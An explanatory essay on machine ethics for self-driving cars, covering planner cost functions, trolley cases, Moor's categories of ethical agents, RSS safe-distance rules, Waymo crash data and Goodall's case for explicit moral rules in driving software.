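# Must autonomous machines be designed with moral reasoning, or are perception and control enough?

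## How an autonomous machine decides, and what building in ethics could mean

Machine ethics is the branch of AI ethics concerned with how machines should behave when no human directs them from moment to moment, and whether engineers can build good conduct into them. Its examples range from cash machines to armed drones, but the one with the most evidence is the automated car, which drives itself without a human ready to take over. People who work on these cars disagree about the role of ethics. Some engineers hold that the car has to see well and move safely, and that moral philosophy helps with neither. Others want moral principles written into the software. Still others accept that the task raises moral questions but hold that the car's designers must answer them. Whether any of this applies to weapons is a separate dispute.

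These cars already carry paying passengers. In December 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was running 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, and its rivals Motional and Zoox were both carrying riders in Las Vegas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from some 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November, after three of them drove into a construction zone, and Waymo has since stopped paid freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Tesla had driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa by September, according to dpa-AFX's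 *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). In China, the operator Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. Its competitor Baidu also has fully driverless cars in Dubai, which riders book through Uber, as Leggett (2026) reported in *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*.

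### From sensing to steering

An automated car uses sensors to detect its surroundings and actuators to turn the wheels and work the brakes. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, divide the software that connects the two into perception, planning and control. Engineers often add prediction as a separate step between perception and planning. To see what each step does, suppose an automated car is doing 50 km/h along a narrow two-lane street. Ahead, a cyclist is riding near the kerb at 18 km/h, and another car is coming the other way.

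Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects. Cameras return pixels, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points. The software groups these, labels one group a cyclist, and estimates her position and speed, with a margin of error. A cyclist is a vulnerable road user, someone without a vehicle's protection. The label matters because if the software mistakes her for a signpost, no later step will predict that she might move.

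The prediction step assigns a probability to each thing she may do next, for example 98 per cent to staying on course and 2 per cent to swerving to avoid a pothole.

Lim and Taeihagh describe three levels of planning. Mission planning picks the route across town, behavioural planning sets a local aim such as overtaking, and motion planning works out the movements that achieve it. The software for this last level, the motion planner, compares possible paths and speeds and picks one. Here it has three options: pass the cyclist at once with a one-metre gap; pass her at once with a two-metre gap, which takes the car over the centre line; or slow down, wait behind her until the oncoming car has gone by, and then pass.

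Control converts the chosen path into a steering angle and a speed, and the actuators apply them. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the car can abandon an overtaking move if the cyclist wobbles.

### The cost function

To choose among the three paths the planner needs a way of ranking them. A cost function is the formula by which it scores each possible path, and the lowest score wins. Real ones have many terms. A simple one is a weighted sum of three:

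cost = (w₁ × collision risk) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × discomfort)

A person's risk here is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and the first term adds up the risks to everyone nearby. Severity runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for death. Suppose that if the cyclist swerves while the car is passing at one metre, the chance of a collision is 1 in 500. She has a 2 per cent chance of swerving, so the overall chance of a collision is 40 in a million. With a severity of 0.5, her risk is 20 in a million. At two metres her risk falls to 4 in a million, but the people in the oncoming car now bear a risk of 6 in a million, for a total of 10. The remaining figures are also invented.

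| Path | Collision risk (per million) | Delay (seconds) | Discomfort (hardest braking or swerving, m/s²) | Cost, all weights at 1 | Cost, delay weight at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at one metre | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Pass at two metres, over the centre line | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Wait, then pass | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 15 |

With every weight at 1, the car waits. With the delay weight at 2, it pulls out over the centre line, although the sensor data and the prediction for the cyclist are the same. The decision changes at a delay weight of about 1.33. The formula also has no term for who bears the risk, so it adds the cyclist's risk of 4 to the risk of 6 for the people in the oncoming car and uses only the total of 10. Some researchers have designed planners that include such a term.

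The company that builds the car sets the weights. Lim and Taeihagh describe planning algorithms as making decisions "based on selected preferences and criterion". Engineers select these, typically by trying a set of values in simulation, checking the resulting driving, and adjusting. The cyclist has no say in this, and the passenger usually doesn't either.

All of that assumes hand-written software, with a weight for delay that an engineer can find and change. A learned driving system gets its behaviour from training on data. Lim and Taeihagh explain that a machine-learning program works through examples of inputs and outputs, learns how much each input should count towards the output, and keeps the version that makes the smallest prediction errors on fresh data, by criteria that people set beforehand. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according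 to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. "End-to-end" means that one trained network covers the path from camera images to driving commands. Motional paused its rollout to redesign its technology around large AI models, according to BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. A learned system may have no line of code that trades six seconds against a cyclist's safety. It still makes that trade, through a great many learned numbers, and people influence it through the driving they collect as examples and the results they reward in training. Companies can also combine the two methods, for instance by putting hand-written safety limits around a learned planner.

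### The trolley case

Philosophers argued about choices between harms long before motion planners existed. A trolley case is an imagined choice between two actions with known outcomes, each of which harms someone. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives four conditions for the car version. The car must choose one of two actions; it can correctly predict what each will lead to; each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties; and neither action satisfies the interests of all the parties. His example, taken from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, is a car that can continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

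The British philosopher Philippa Foot published the original in 1967. The brakes of a trolley fail, and the driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Foot compared this with a second case, in which a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Both choices would sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people think that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not kill the patient. Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, from positive duties, such as the duty to give aid. The driver faces two negative duties, not to kill five and not to kill one, and may choose the lesser breach. The surgeon would breach a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the "trolley problem" and added variants, including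 one in which a bystander on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it.

Such cases change one feature and hold everything else fixed to see whether the moral verdict changes. In Foot's pair, the verdict differs even though the number of deaths is the same, which suggests that the number of deaths is not the only thing that matters.

The car behind the cyclist is not in a trolley case, because it fails the second condition: it does not know whether she will swerve. Keeling has a similar example, a car that must decide how heavily to brake at a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out. Whichever sort of dilemma one has in mind, he argues, someone has to settle which values the car's decision software should reflect, and he calls this the moral design problem. He also sets out the standard model of choice under uncertainty, expected utility. Each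 way the world might turn out, ωᵢ, has a probability, cr(ωᵢ), and each action leads to some outcome xᵢ in that world, whose moral value is u(xᵢ). The car should take the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

The cost function above works in much the same way, except that it minimizes cost instead of maximizing value. Prediction supplies the probabilities (0.98 and 0.02 for the cyclist), and the severity scale and weights serve as u. Better cameras and forecasts improve the probabilities but don't change the severity scale or the weights. Keeling adds that u need not measure harm alone. It can assign different values to the car killing a pedestrian and the car allowing the pedestrian to die, and so account for Foot's distinction.

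### Four kinds of ethical agent

"Building in ethics" could mean specifying u more carefully, or something far more ambitious. The philosopher James Moor sorted the possibilities in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and later writers still use his scheme.

An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey of Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders. A machine belongs to this category because of its effects, whatever its software is like. Moor imagines a program that compares dates and has the millennium bug. It does good until the year 2000 and harm afterwards, although its code stays the same.

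An implicit ethical agent behaves well because ethical considerations are built into its design, usually as safety or security features, but it has no moral principles represented in it. A cash machine, for example, gives out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and limits daily withdrawals, but it contains no principle about honesty or theft.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it. He takes his example from fiction, using the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Moor thinks the laws are inadequate, since a robot that took the first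 one seriously might have to roam the world preventing accidents.

A full ethical agent makes such judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). No current machine qualifies. Moor's example is a normal adult human, and he doubts that robots will qualify in the foreseeable future, if ever. He does not think a machine must be a full ethical agent to be an explicit one, because a chess program plays well without being conscious of the game.

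One machine can be of several kinds at once. The car behind the cyclist is an ethical-impact agent on any reading, and its wide margins and early braking also make it an implicit one. It is less clear whether its risk term makes it explicit. The literature on planners uses "explicit moral rule" to mean a moral principle represented in the software and used in its calculation, and "minimise the total risk to people" arguably qualifies. But Moor's explicit agents also interpret general principles and adjust them to fit the case, which a planner that applies one fixed formula to every street does not do. The label "artificial moral agent", for a machine said to make moral decisions itself, fits only machines that meet Moor's stricter definition, if it fits any.

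### Three questions that the debate runs together

A machine's conduct has moral content if it can benefit or wrong somebody. A car that risks injuring a cyclist to save six seconds easily meets this condition, whatever software it runs on.

Must the machine calculate with moral quantities? These are numbers that represent something morally important, such as the probability and severity of an injury to a person, or that person's share of the total risk. The planner above uses one, the cash machine uses none, and a car could perhaps manage without any. Engineers could make it pass cyclists at a fixed distance of two metres and forbid it to cross the centre line when another car is in view. Somebody would already have weighed the cyclist's safety against the delay, so the software would calculate only with distances.

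To reason morally, a machine would have to identify the considerations that matter in a situation, recognise when they conflict, and resolve the conflict in a way it could justify. Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity is not moral reasoning, because the program would do the same calculation whether the severity figure stood for an injury or a dented door.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next, but people on both sides often argue as if it did. Moor concludes that we will have to give robots more ethical capabilities as they become more autonomous, and he cites armed drones operating where civilians are present. The civilians' presence gives the drone's actions moral content, but it does not establish that the drone itself must reason from moral principles, since stricter limits on where commanders may send it might protect the same people.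 The opposite mistake is to conclude that a planner's actions have no moral content because it only minimises a number, when part of that number is the risk to the cyclist.

Keeping the questions apart also shows where the parties disagree. An engineer who thinks perception and control are enough can accept that hitting a cyclist is a moral matter, but must deny that the software needs moral terms to avoid it. Someone who wants explicit moral rules in the planner is committed to moral quantities, but not necessarily to a machine that reasons. Someone who assigns the moral reasoning to the designers can accept or reject a risk term in the formula, as long as the choice is attributed to the designers rather than the car.

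## The case that the task is perception and control

Engineers have given much the same answer to the trolley case for ten years. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X division, said that in millions of miles the company's cars had never had to choose between hitting a pushchair and hitting a grandmother. If one ever did, "usually that would mean you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier", so an engineer who wants to save lives should work on preventing those earlier mistakes. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* also quotes his advice for a car that does face the choice, which is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Chatham reasoned that the car has more certain information about what is directly in front of it than about what is to the side, and that it can control hard braking more precisely than a swerve. He allowed that an extreme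 enough situation might be an exception.

Mercedes-Benz reached a similar position after an embarrassing interview. At the Paris Motor Show that October, Christoph von Hugo, who managed its driver assistance and safety systems, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that an automated Mercedes should "save the one in the car". Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reported this as a decision to favour passengers, but von Hugo's reason had more to do with uncertainty. He said that a car might sacrifice itself for people outside it with no certainty about what would happen to them afterwards. The parent company, Daimler, replied that the magazine had misquoted him. In a statement that Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed in full, Daimler said that no programmer or machine has the right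 to compare the worth of people's lives, and that German law forbids deciding for one person and against another. This is a strict moral principle, but a company can obey it by leaving such comparisons out of the software. Daimler and von Hugo agreed that the engineering should keep cars out of these situations. Von Hugo said this was 99 per cent of the work, and Daimler said it was developing cars to avoid them completely.

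David Twohig, a former Waymo director, went further in August 2026, saying that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't, because they design the car never to get into such a situation and never to react too late. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reported that Volvo Autonomous Solutions takes the same view, but added a sceptical "Vraiment?" ("Really?"). The scepticism is fair, because a car needs room to stop and sometimes doesn't have it.

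### How much room a car needs

A car covers some distance before its brakes act and some more while they slow it down. At a speed v, with a delay t and a constant deceleration a,

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Suppose an automated car takes 0.2 seconds to detect a hazard and start braking, and its tyres can slow it by 7 m/s² on a dry road. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act and 13.8 metres under braking, for a total of about 17 metres. At 100 km/h, these distances are 5.6 and 55.1 metres, for a total of about 61. Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled before the brakes act and quadruples the braking distance.

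Now let a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead of the car, at 50 km/h. After the delay it has 9.2 metres left. Its speed when it reaches her is

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 9.2) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 29 km/h. So the car hits her, although nothing in it has malfunctioned and it reacted faster than any person could.

The car still does far better than a human driver. A driver who takes a full second to react covers 13.9 metres in that time and hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), the philosopher Rebecca Davnall cites a study by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander in which a pedestrian's risk of dying was more than five times as high at an impact speed of 50 km/h as at 30. The car's fast reaction has therefore removed most of the danger to her, without any rule about whom to hit. If she had come into view 4.6 metres further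 away, a distance the car covers in a third of a second, it would have stopped before reaching her.

The engineers' best argument doesn't depend on Twohig's "never". A rule for choosing victims can help only if the car is too close to stop, has somewhere else to go, can get there, and can tell who will be hurt on each path. Earlier detection and harder braking help in nearly all of those cases too, and they also help in the ordinary emergency, where one person steps into the road and there is nobody to choose between. If ordinary emergencies vastly outnumber dilemmas, as Chatham's experience suggests, a team that wants to prevent deaths should spend its time on the third of a second. But the evidence that they do is thin, and it comes largely from companies that would rather not discuss the alternative.

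The same arithmetic raises a difficulty for the view that sensors and brakes are the whole task. At 40 km/h the car would have stopped in 11 metres, with one metre to spare. But because no camera can see through a parked van, the car would have to pass every one at 19 km/h or less to be certain of stopping for a person who might step out 3 metres ahead. Somebody has to decide how much to slow traffic for pedestrians who usually aren't there.

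Some engineers accept this. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, Stephen Zoepf, then head of Stanford's automotive research centre, called agonising over the trolley problem "not productive". But he thought the important ethical question was how much risk society would accept from self-driving cars, such as how fast they should be allowed to go.

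### Braking straight or swerving

Davnall argues that when a well-maintained automated car will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking, it should brake straight. She says this is always less risky, provided that none of the things the car might hit is another vehicle on the road.

Her argument starts from tyre grip. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, and it starts to slide when the total force on it passes a limit. She compares this limit to a budget that braking and steering share. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less, so that any collision happens at a higher speed, or go over the limit and skid.

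Suppose the pedestrian is again 12 metres ahead and the tyres can accelerate the car at no more than 7 m/s² in any direction. To move two metres sideways in the 9.2 metres that remain after the delay, without braking, the car would need about 9 m/s². If it used all its grip for steering, it would move about a metre and a half sideways and still be doing 50 km/h when it drew level with her. Braking in a straight line would reduce its speed at that point to 29 km/h.

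A skid adds to the danger because the car may spin and hit something side-on. Davnall cites driver death rates of 3 per cent in frontal collisions and 25 per cent in side impacts at an impact speed of 30 mph, rising to 17 and 85 per cent at 40 mph. Pedestrians can also predict the path of a car that brakes in a straight line. If a car swerves towards the pavement to avoid children who have run into the road, the children may jump back onto the pavement at the same moment.

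To justify the extra risk of a swerve, the car would also have to establish that the people ahead matter much more than whoever is to the side, or greatly outnumber them. Its sensors view a crowd from the side, so they may miss a person standing behind another. They can't detect that a pedestrian is drunk, as in one of the cases Davnall discusses, or has a criminal record. A car that needed such facts would have to collect them constantly about everyone on the street, because a crash leaves no time to look them up. Davnall thinks the loss of privacy alone rules this out. She concludes that the car must choose between a controlled manoeuvre and a wildly uncontrolled one, whereas a trolley driver has two comparable options. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has made a related point about speed and control.

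The argument is strong in town and weaker on a fast road. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) note in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that braking is generally the more feasible way to avoid a crash at low speeds and steering at high ones. This is because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, whereas the time needed to move two metres sideways doesn't change. At 100 km/h the car needs 61 metres to stop, but with the same tyres and delay it could move two metres sideways in about 27. Davnall argues that a swerve at such speeds takes the tyres so close to their limit that it would be "absurdly risky". It would be risky, and the 27 metres don't include straightening up again. But if the next lane is empty, hitting a stationary obstacle at motorway speed isn't the safe choice. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving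 systems, requires a car to veer into the next lane if that avoids a crash without causing another. This rule doesn't conflict with Davnall's advice against swerving where both paths end in a collision. But she extends that advice to open roads, mostly because the verge may hide bumps and ditches, which an empty lane doesn't have.

Davnall is more tentative about cases with several vehicles. If a lorry crosses into the car's lane, braking to a halt does little to reduce the impact. She also imagines a tarpaulin blowing into the road while a lorry follows close behind. The best outcome is to brake gently and run over the tarpaulin, but the car can only do that if it can decide which objects are worth avoiding even if that causes a rear-end collision. She still favours hard braking as the general policy, but admits that her justification for it in these cases is incomplete.

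### A formula for a safe distance

Both the stopping sum and Davnall's argument deal with an emergency that has already begun. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to keep a car out of one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a minimum standard for every automated car. According to *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, but not that it will never be in one.

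Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, sets out its five rules. The car must not hit the vehicle in front or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where its view is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it has to do so. The first rule has this formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in a lane:

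d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The first three terms add up how far the rear car travels in a bad case. The first two cover its response time, when it speeds up at rate a instead of braking. The third covers the distance it then takes to stop at b_r, the gentlest braking it can be counted on to apply. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping at b_f, the hardest braking expected of it. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

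Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and that the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at no more than 7 m/s². The four terms are 6.9, 0.3, 27.7 and 13.8 metres, and the minimum gap is about 21 metres. The table changes one of these invented values at a time and shows how many cars an hour a lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

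| Setting | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 21 m | 1,900 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 12 m | 3,000 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 25 m | 1,700 |
| Response time of 1 second | 33 m | 1,300 |

A similar formula sets the minimum distance to the side. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if both distances are too short, according to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026). The car must then make a "proper response", such as braking, to restore the gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that these responses can be harsh, because they are chosen without regard to comfort or fuel use. A company can also use RSS as a hand-written check on a learned planner.

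Weast, who worked at Mobileye's owner Intel, takes close to the strongest version of the engineers' position. He argues that if the car follows the rules, nothing on it breaks and everyone else behaves within the assumed limits, there should be no accidents, so only a sensor failure could cause one. Safety then becomes a perception problem. He proposes giving the car two separate sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. That figure depends on the failures being independent, and heavy rain can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time.

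The more serious objection is to the assumed limits, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Weast himself explains that a car which had to be certain of never hitting the one in front would have to assume that every vehicle brakes like a racing car. It would stay so far back that it "would worsen traffic flow" and be of little use. The settings therefore balance safety and usefulness, and he expects companies to tune them to local expectations. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat dry pavement and argues that using a single worst-case distance for both would produce a car that nobody wants. *SafeCast* (2025) estimates the limits from recorded traffic, partly to make its predictions less over-cautious. But recordings mostly show how hard people usually brake rather than how hard they could, and underestimating the front car's braking shortens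 the gap that the car behind keeps.

The proof in RSS is sound, but it starts from numbers that someone has to supply. In the table, assuming that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 lets the lane carry over a thousand more cars an hour, but the guarantee no longer holds if the road is wet and the car manages only 4. Engineers can reply that somebody chose the safety margin for every bridge, and nobody calls that moral reasoning. There is a separate dispute over whether settings like these, or the threshold at which software treats a shape as a person, amount to value judgments.

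### Waymo's crash record

The engineers can also cite crash data. The most useful recent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash reports that US companies must file for automated vehicles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. Because the companies also report bumps that no ordinary driver would call the police about, the researchers read the accounts of driverless crashes and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. By that count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million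 Waymo miles.

Waymo's crash data fit the argument about early braking. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones, which addresses a concern from 2016, when Techdirt wrote that automated cars were getting rear-ended because they drove too carefully.

This result applies only to the driverless cars in the study. It depends on people reading each account, a method the researchers call unsustainable as the fleets grow, and part of the mileage data came from Waymo. Most police-reportable crashes are also minor, so the 68 per cent figure provides little evidence about deaths.

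Waymo's own figures cover more miles and worse injuries. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports that over more than 220 million miles its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did on the same roads. There were also 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries and 84 per cent fewer crashes with cyclists, so people outside the cars benefit too. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, notes that these are the company's numbers but says peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. Waymo employees wrote the paper he links to in support, which covers 56.7 million miles. The insurers' study therefore matters more, even though it measures a less important outcome.

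The crash record supports the claim that a car can be much safer than a human driver before anyone has solved the trolley problem, which is most of what the engineers claim. It can't show that sensors and brakes alone are responsible, because a crash rate depends on the whole car, including whatever weights its planner gives to delay and to other people's safety.

Stopping when in doubt can also hold up other traffic, even when it keeps passengers safe. In December 2025, a fire at a substation knocked out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as designed, but some sent remote staff requests for confirmation before moving. Slotkin writes that the requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and that cars sat in clusters at dark junctions with their hazard lights on while other drivers honked and cut around them.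 Nobody was hurt, and Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night.

### Waymo's Reference Driver

Waymo puts a simulated driver into the same situation as a particular crash to judge whether a good human driver would have avoided it, which crash rates don't show. Its earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired person with their eyes on the conflict and mainly predicts when that person would react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* applies NIEON to reconstructed fatal crashes. The 2026 paper separates the ability to stay out of conflicts from the ability to respond well once in one, which a crash rate combines.

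In June 2026 Waymo and the Delft University of Technology published a successor, the Reference Driver, which also predicts what the person would do. Waymo (2026) describes it as a benchmark for its cars, much as a crash-test dummy is for a car's bodywork. It doesn't drive the cars. Four of the seven people who wrote the journal paper work at Waymo and three at Delft.

The model uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to minimise surprise. A crash counts as surprising because drivers neither expect nor want one. Schumann and colleagues describe a simulated driver that estimates another car's distance and speed from how big it looks and how fast its apparent size grows, and that cannot detect growth below a certain rate. The simulated driver then predicts many paths the other car might take. Until the other car breaks a rule, most of these paths are lawful. Surprise builds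 up as the current plan looks worse, and when the total passes a threshold, the simulated driver searches for a new plan. It scores plans by whether they keep up speed, stay in the lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, leave a safety margin, and prevent a collision or at least reduce the impact speed.

In one run, a car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 19 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

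The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two situations, then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turns right on red into the driver's path. Its response times and choices of manoeuvre were close to those of human drivers, with some exceptions. In another scenario, run in a simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane. Most people steered clear when it crossed at a steep angle or only partly entered the lane, but most crashed when it headed straight for them. The model crashed in 82.3 per cent of its runs of the head-on version, and in 51.6 per cent when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans.

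This gives the engineers some support. The model has no rule about victims and measures the severity of a crash by speed alone, yet it reproduces much of what people do in an emergency. Perhaps human drivers don't reason morally in those two seconds either. But the only other party in all three situations is a car, so the tests can't show whether people treat a pedestrian differently.

The benchmark is also open to doubt. Waymo presents the Reference Driver as a careful and competent human, but the researchers fitted it to what ordinary participants did, including their crashes. The drop from 82.3 to 51.6 per cent suggests that a machine with more computing power could do better than those participants. A regulator who required cars only to match the Reference Driver would accept one that crashes about four times in five when another driver comes straight at it.

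## The case that moral rules must be written into the machine

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they still crash, and the case for explicit moral rules starts with those crashes. Goodall (2014) made an early version of this case in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, arguing that automated cars will crash even when nothing in them fails, that some of their decisions before a crash have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software.

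### Goodall's three claims

Even perfect sensors and instant reactions can't prevent every crash. Goodall imagines an automated car waiting at a red light, surrounded by other vehicles, as a distracted lorry driver comes up from behind. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because the car will be in a collision whatever path it takes. A planner can check its path for such states, but on a public road it can only make them less likely, because people and animals move unpredictably. Mobileye concedes that its own safety model, RSS, has the same limit. Taking human drivers off the road wouldn't solve the problem either. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) counts some 380,000 US crashes with wildlife, pedestrians and cyclists in 2000.

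To support the second claim, Goodall adapts an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. This avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane in time, but the bus probably won't, and the vehicles would then collide at the corner, which is more dangerous than a head-on collision. To choose, the car needs a formula such as the collision-risk term in a cost function, which multiplies the severity of each possible outcome of a path by its probability and adds the results.

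Goodall thinks the probabilities are the hardest part technically and the severity function is the hardest part morally. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the car has one passenger and severity again runs from 0 to 1 for each person. Driving off the bridge gives the passenger an expected severity of 0.9. A head-on crash gives the passenger 0.4 and each person on the bus 0.02. Squeezing past has a 10 per cent chance of working. If it fails, it gives the passenger 0.8 and each person on the bus 0.03.

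| Path | 10 people on the bus | 30 people on the bus | 30 people, car's passenger counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 0.90 | **0.90** | 1.80 |
| Hit the bus head-on | **0.60** | 1.00 | **1.40** |
| Squeeze past | 0.99 | 1.53 | 2.25 |

With ten people on the bus, the head-on crash scores lowest. With thirty, the formula sends the car off the bridge, because many small risks now add up to more than one large one. If the manufacturer counts its own customer double, the head-on crash scores lowest again. Better cameras could count the people on the bus, but the manufacturer would still have to decide whether to add up small risks in this way and how much its customer should count. Davnall was also least sure of her advice to brake in a straight line in cases like this, with a large vehicle in the wrong lane.

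Goodall supports the third claim by finding a fault in each of the obvious methods. Engineers like fixed rules, but computers apply them literally. A car that followed Asimov's first law might not brake hard, because braking can cause whiplash, or might not leave the driveway at all. Traffic law is not enough either. In an example Goodall borrows from the philosopher Patrick Lin, a fallen branch blocks the lane on an otherwise empty road. A sensible driver would cross the double line to get around it, but a car that strictly followed the law would wait until somebody cleared the branch.

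A car that minimises total damage avoids that problem but creates another. If it must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalise the rider who took care. The same logic applies to age and sex. Goodall cites the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same crash, and that a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age. A car that could recognise faces could therefore reduce expected deaths by steering towards young men.

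The remaining method is for the machine to learn ethics from examples, much as translation software improved once it learned from texts instead of experts' rules. Goodall points to ALVINN, an early automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University whose neural network learned to steer by watching a human driver for two minutes. But people in a crash often do things they wouldn't defend, such as shoving another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, and a network trained on their driving may copy that. A network also can't explain its choices. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could train a network with a hidden bias towards its own customers, which would show up only in years of crash statistics. The worry has become more practical since 2014 because Tesla now uses a learned driving system.

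His proposal combines the methods in three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on a few public rules: injury is better than death, damage to property is better than injury, and vulnerable road users get the most protection. Where the rules conflict or don't apply, the car should "brake and evade". In the second, a neural network would learn, within the limits of those rules, from crashes and near-crashes that people had scored as more or less ethical. In the third, the software would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language.

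The third claim is in some tension with this conclusion, because if nobody knows how to encode morals, an engineer might reasonably leave them out. Goodall answers that a car with a choice of crashes will rank them somehow, so if morals are left out, somebody still sets the severity function, but without thinking about it. That is a good reason to make the function explicit and open to inspection, but it doesn't support his further statement that an automated car has to "understand and apply ethics in new situations". His own first phase handles new situations by braking and evading, which requires no understanding of ethics and is close to what Chatham recommended at Google.

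### Why braking is also a choice

Lin replies to the engineers that their default of always braking also affects who gets hurt. On a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, hard braking can put the people in the car at more risk than steering round the obstacle would. If two people are in the road and the car could miss one by swerving, not swerving means hitting both. Braking may still be the best policy, but somebody has to defend it against the alternatives, as Davnall did.

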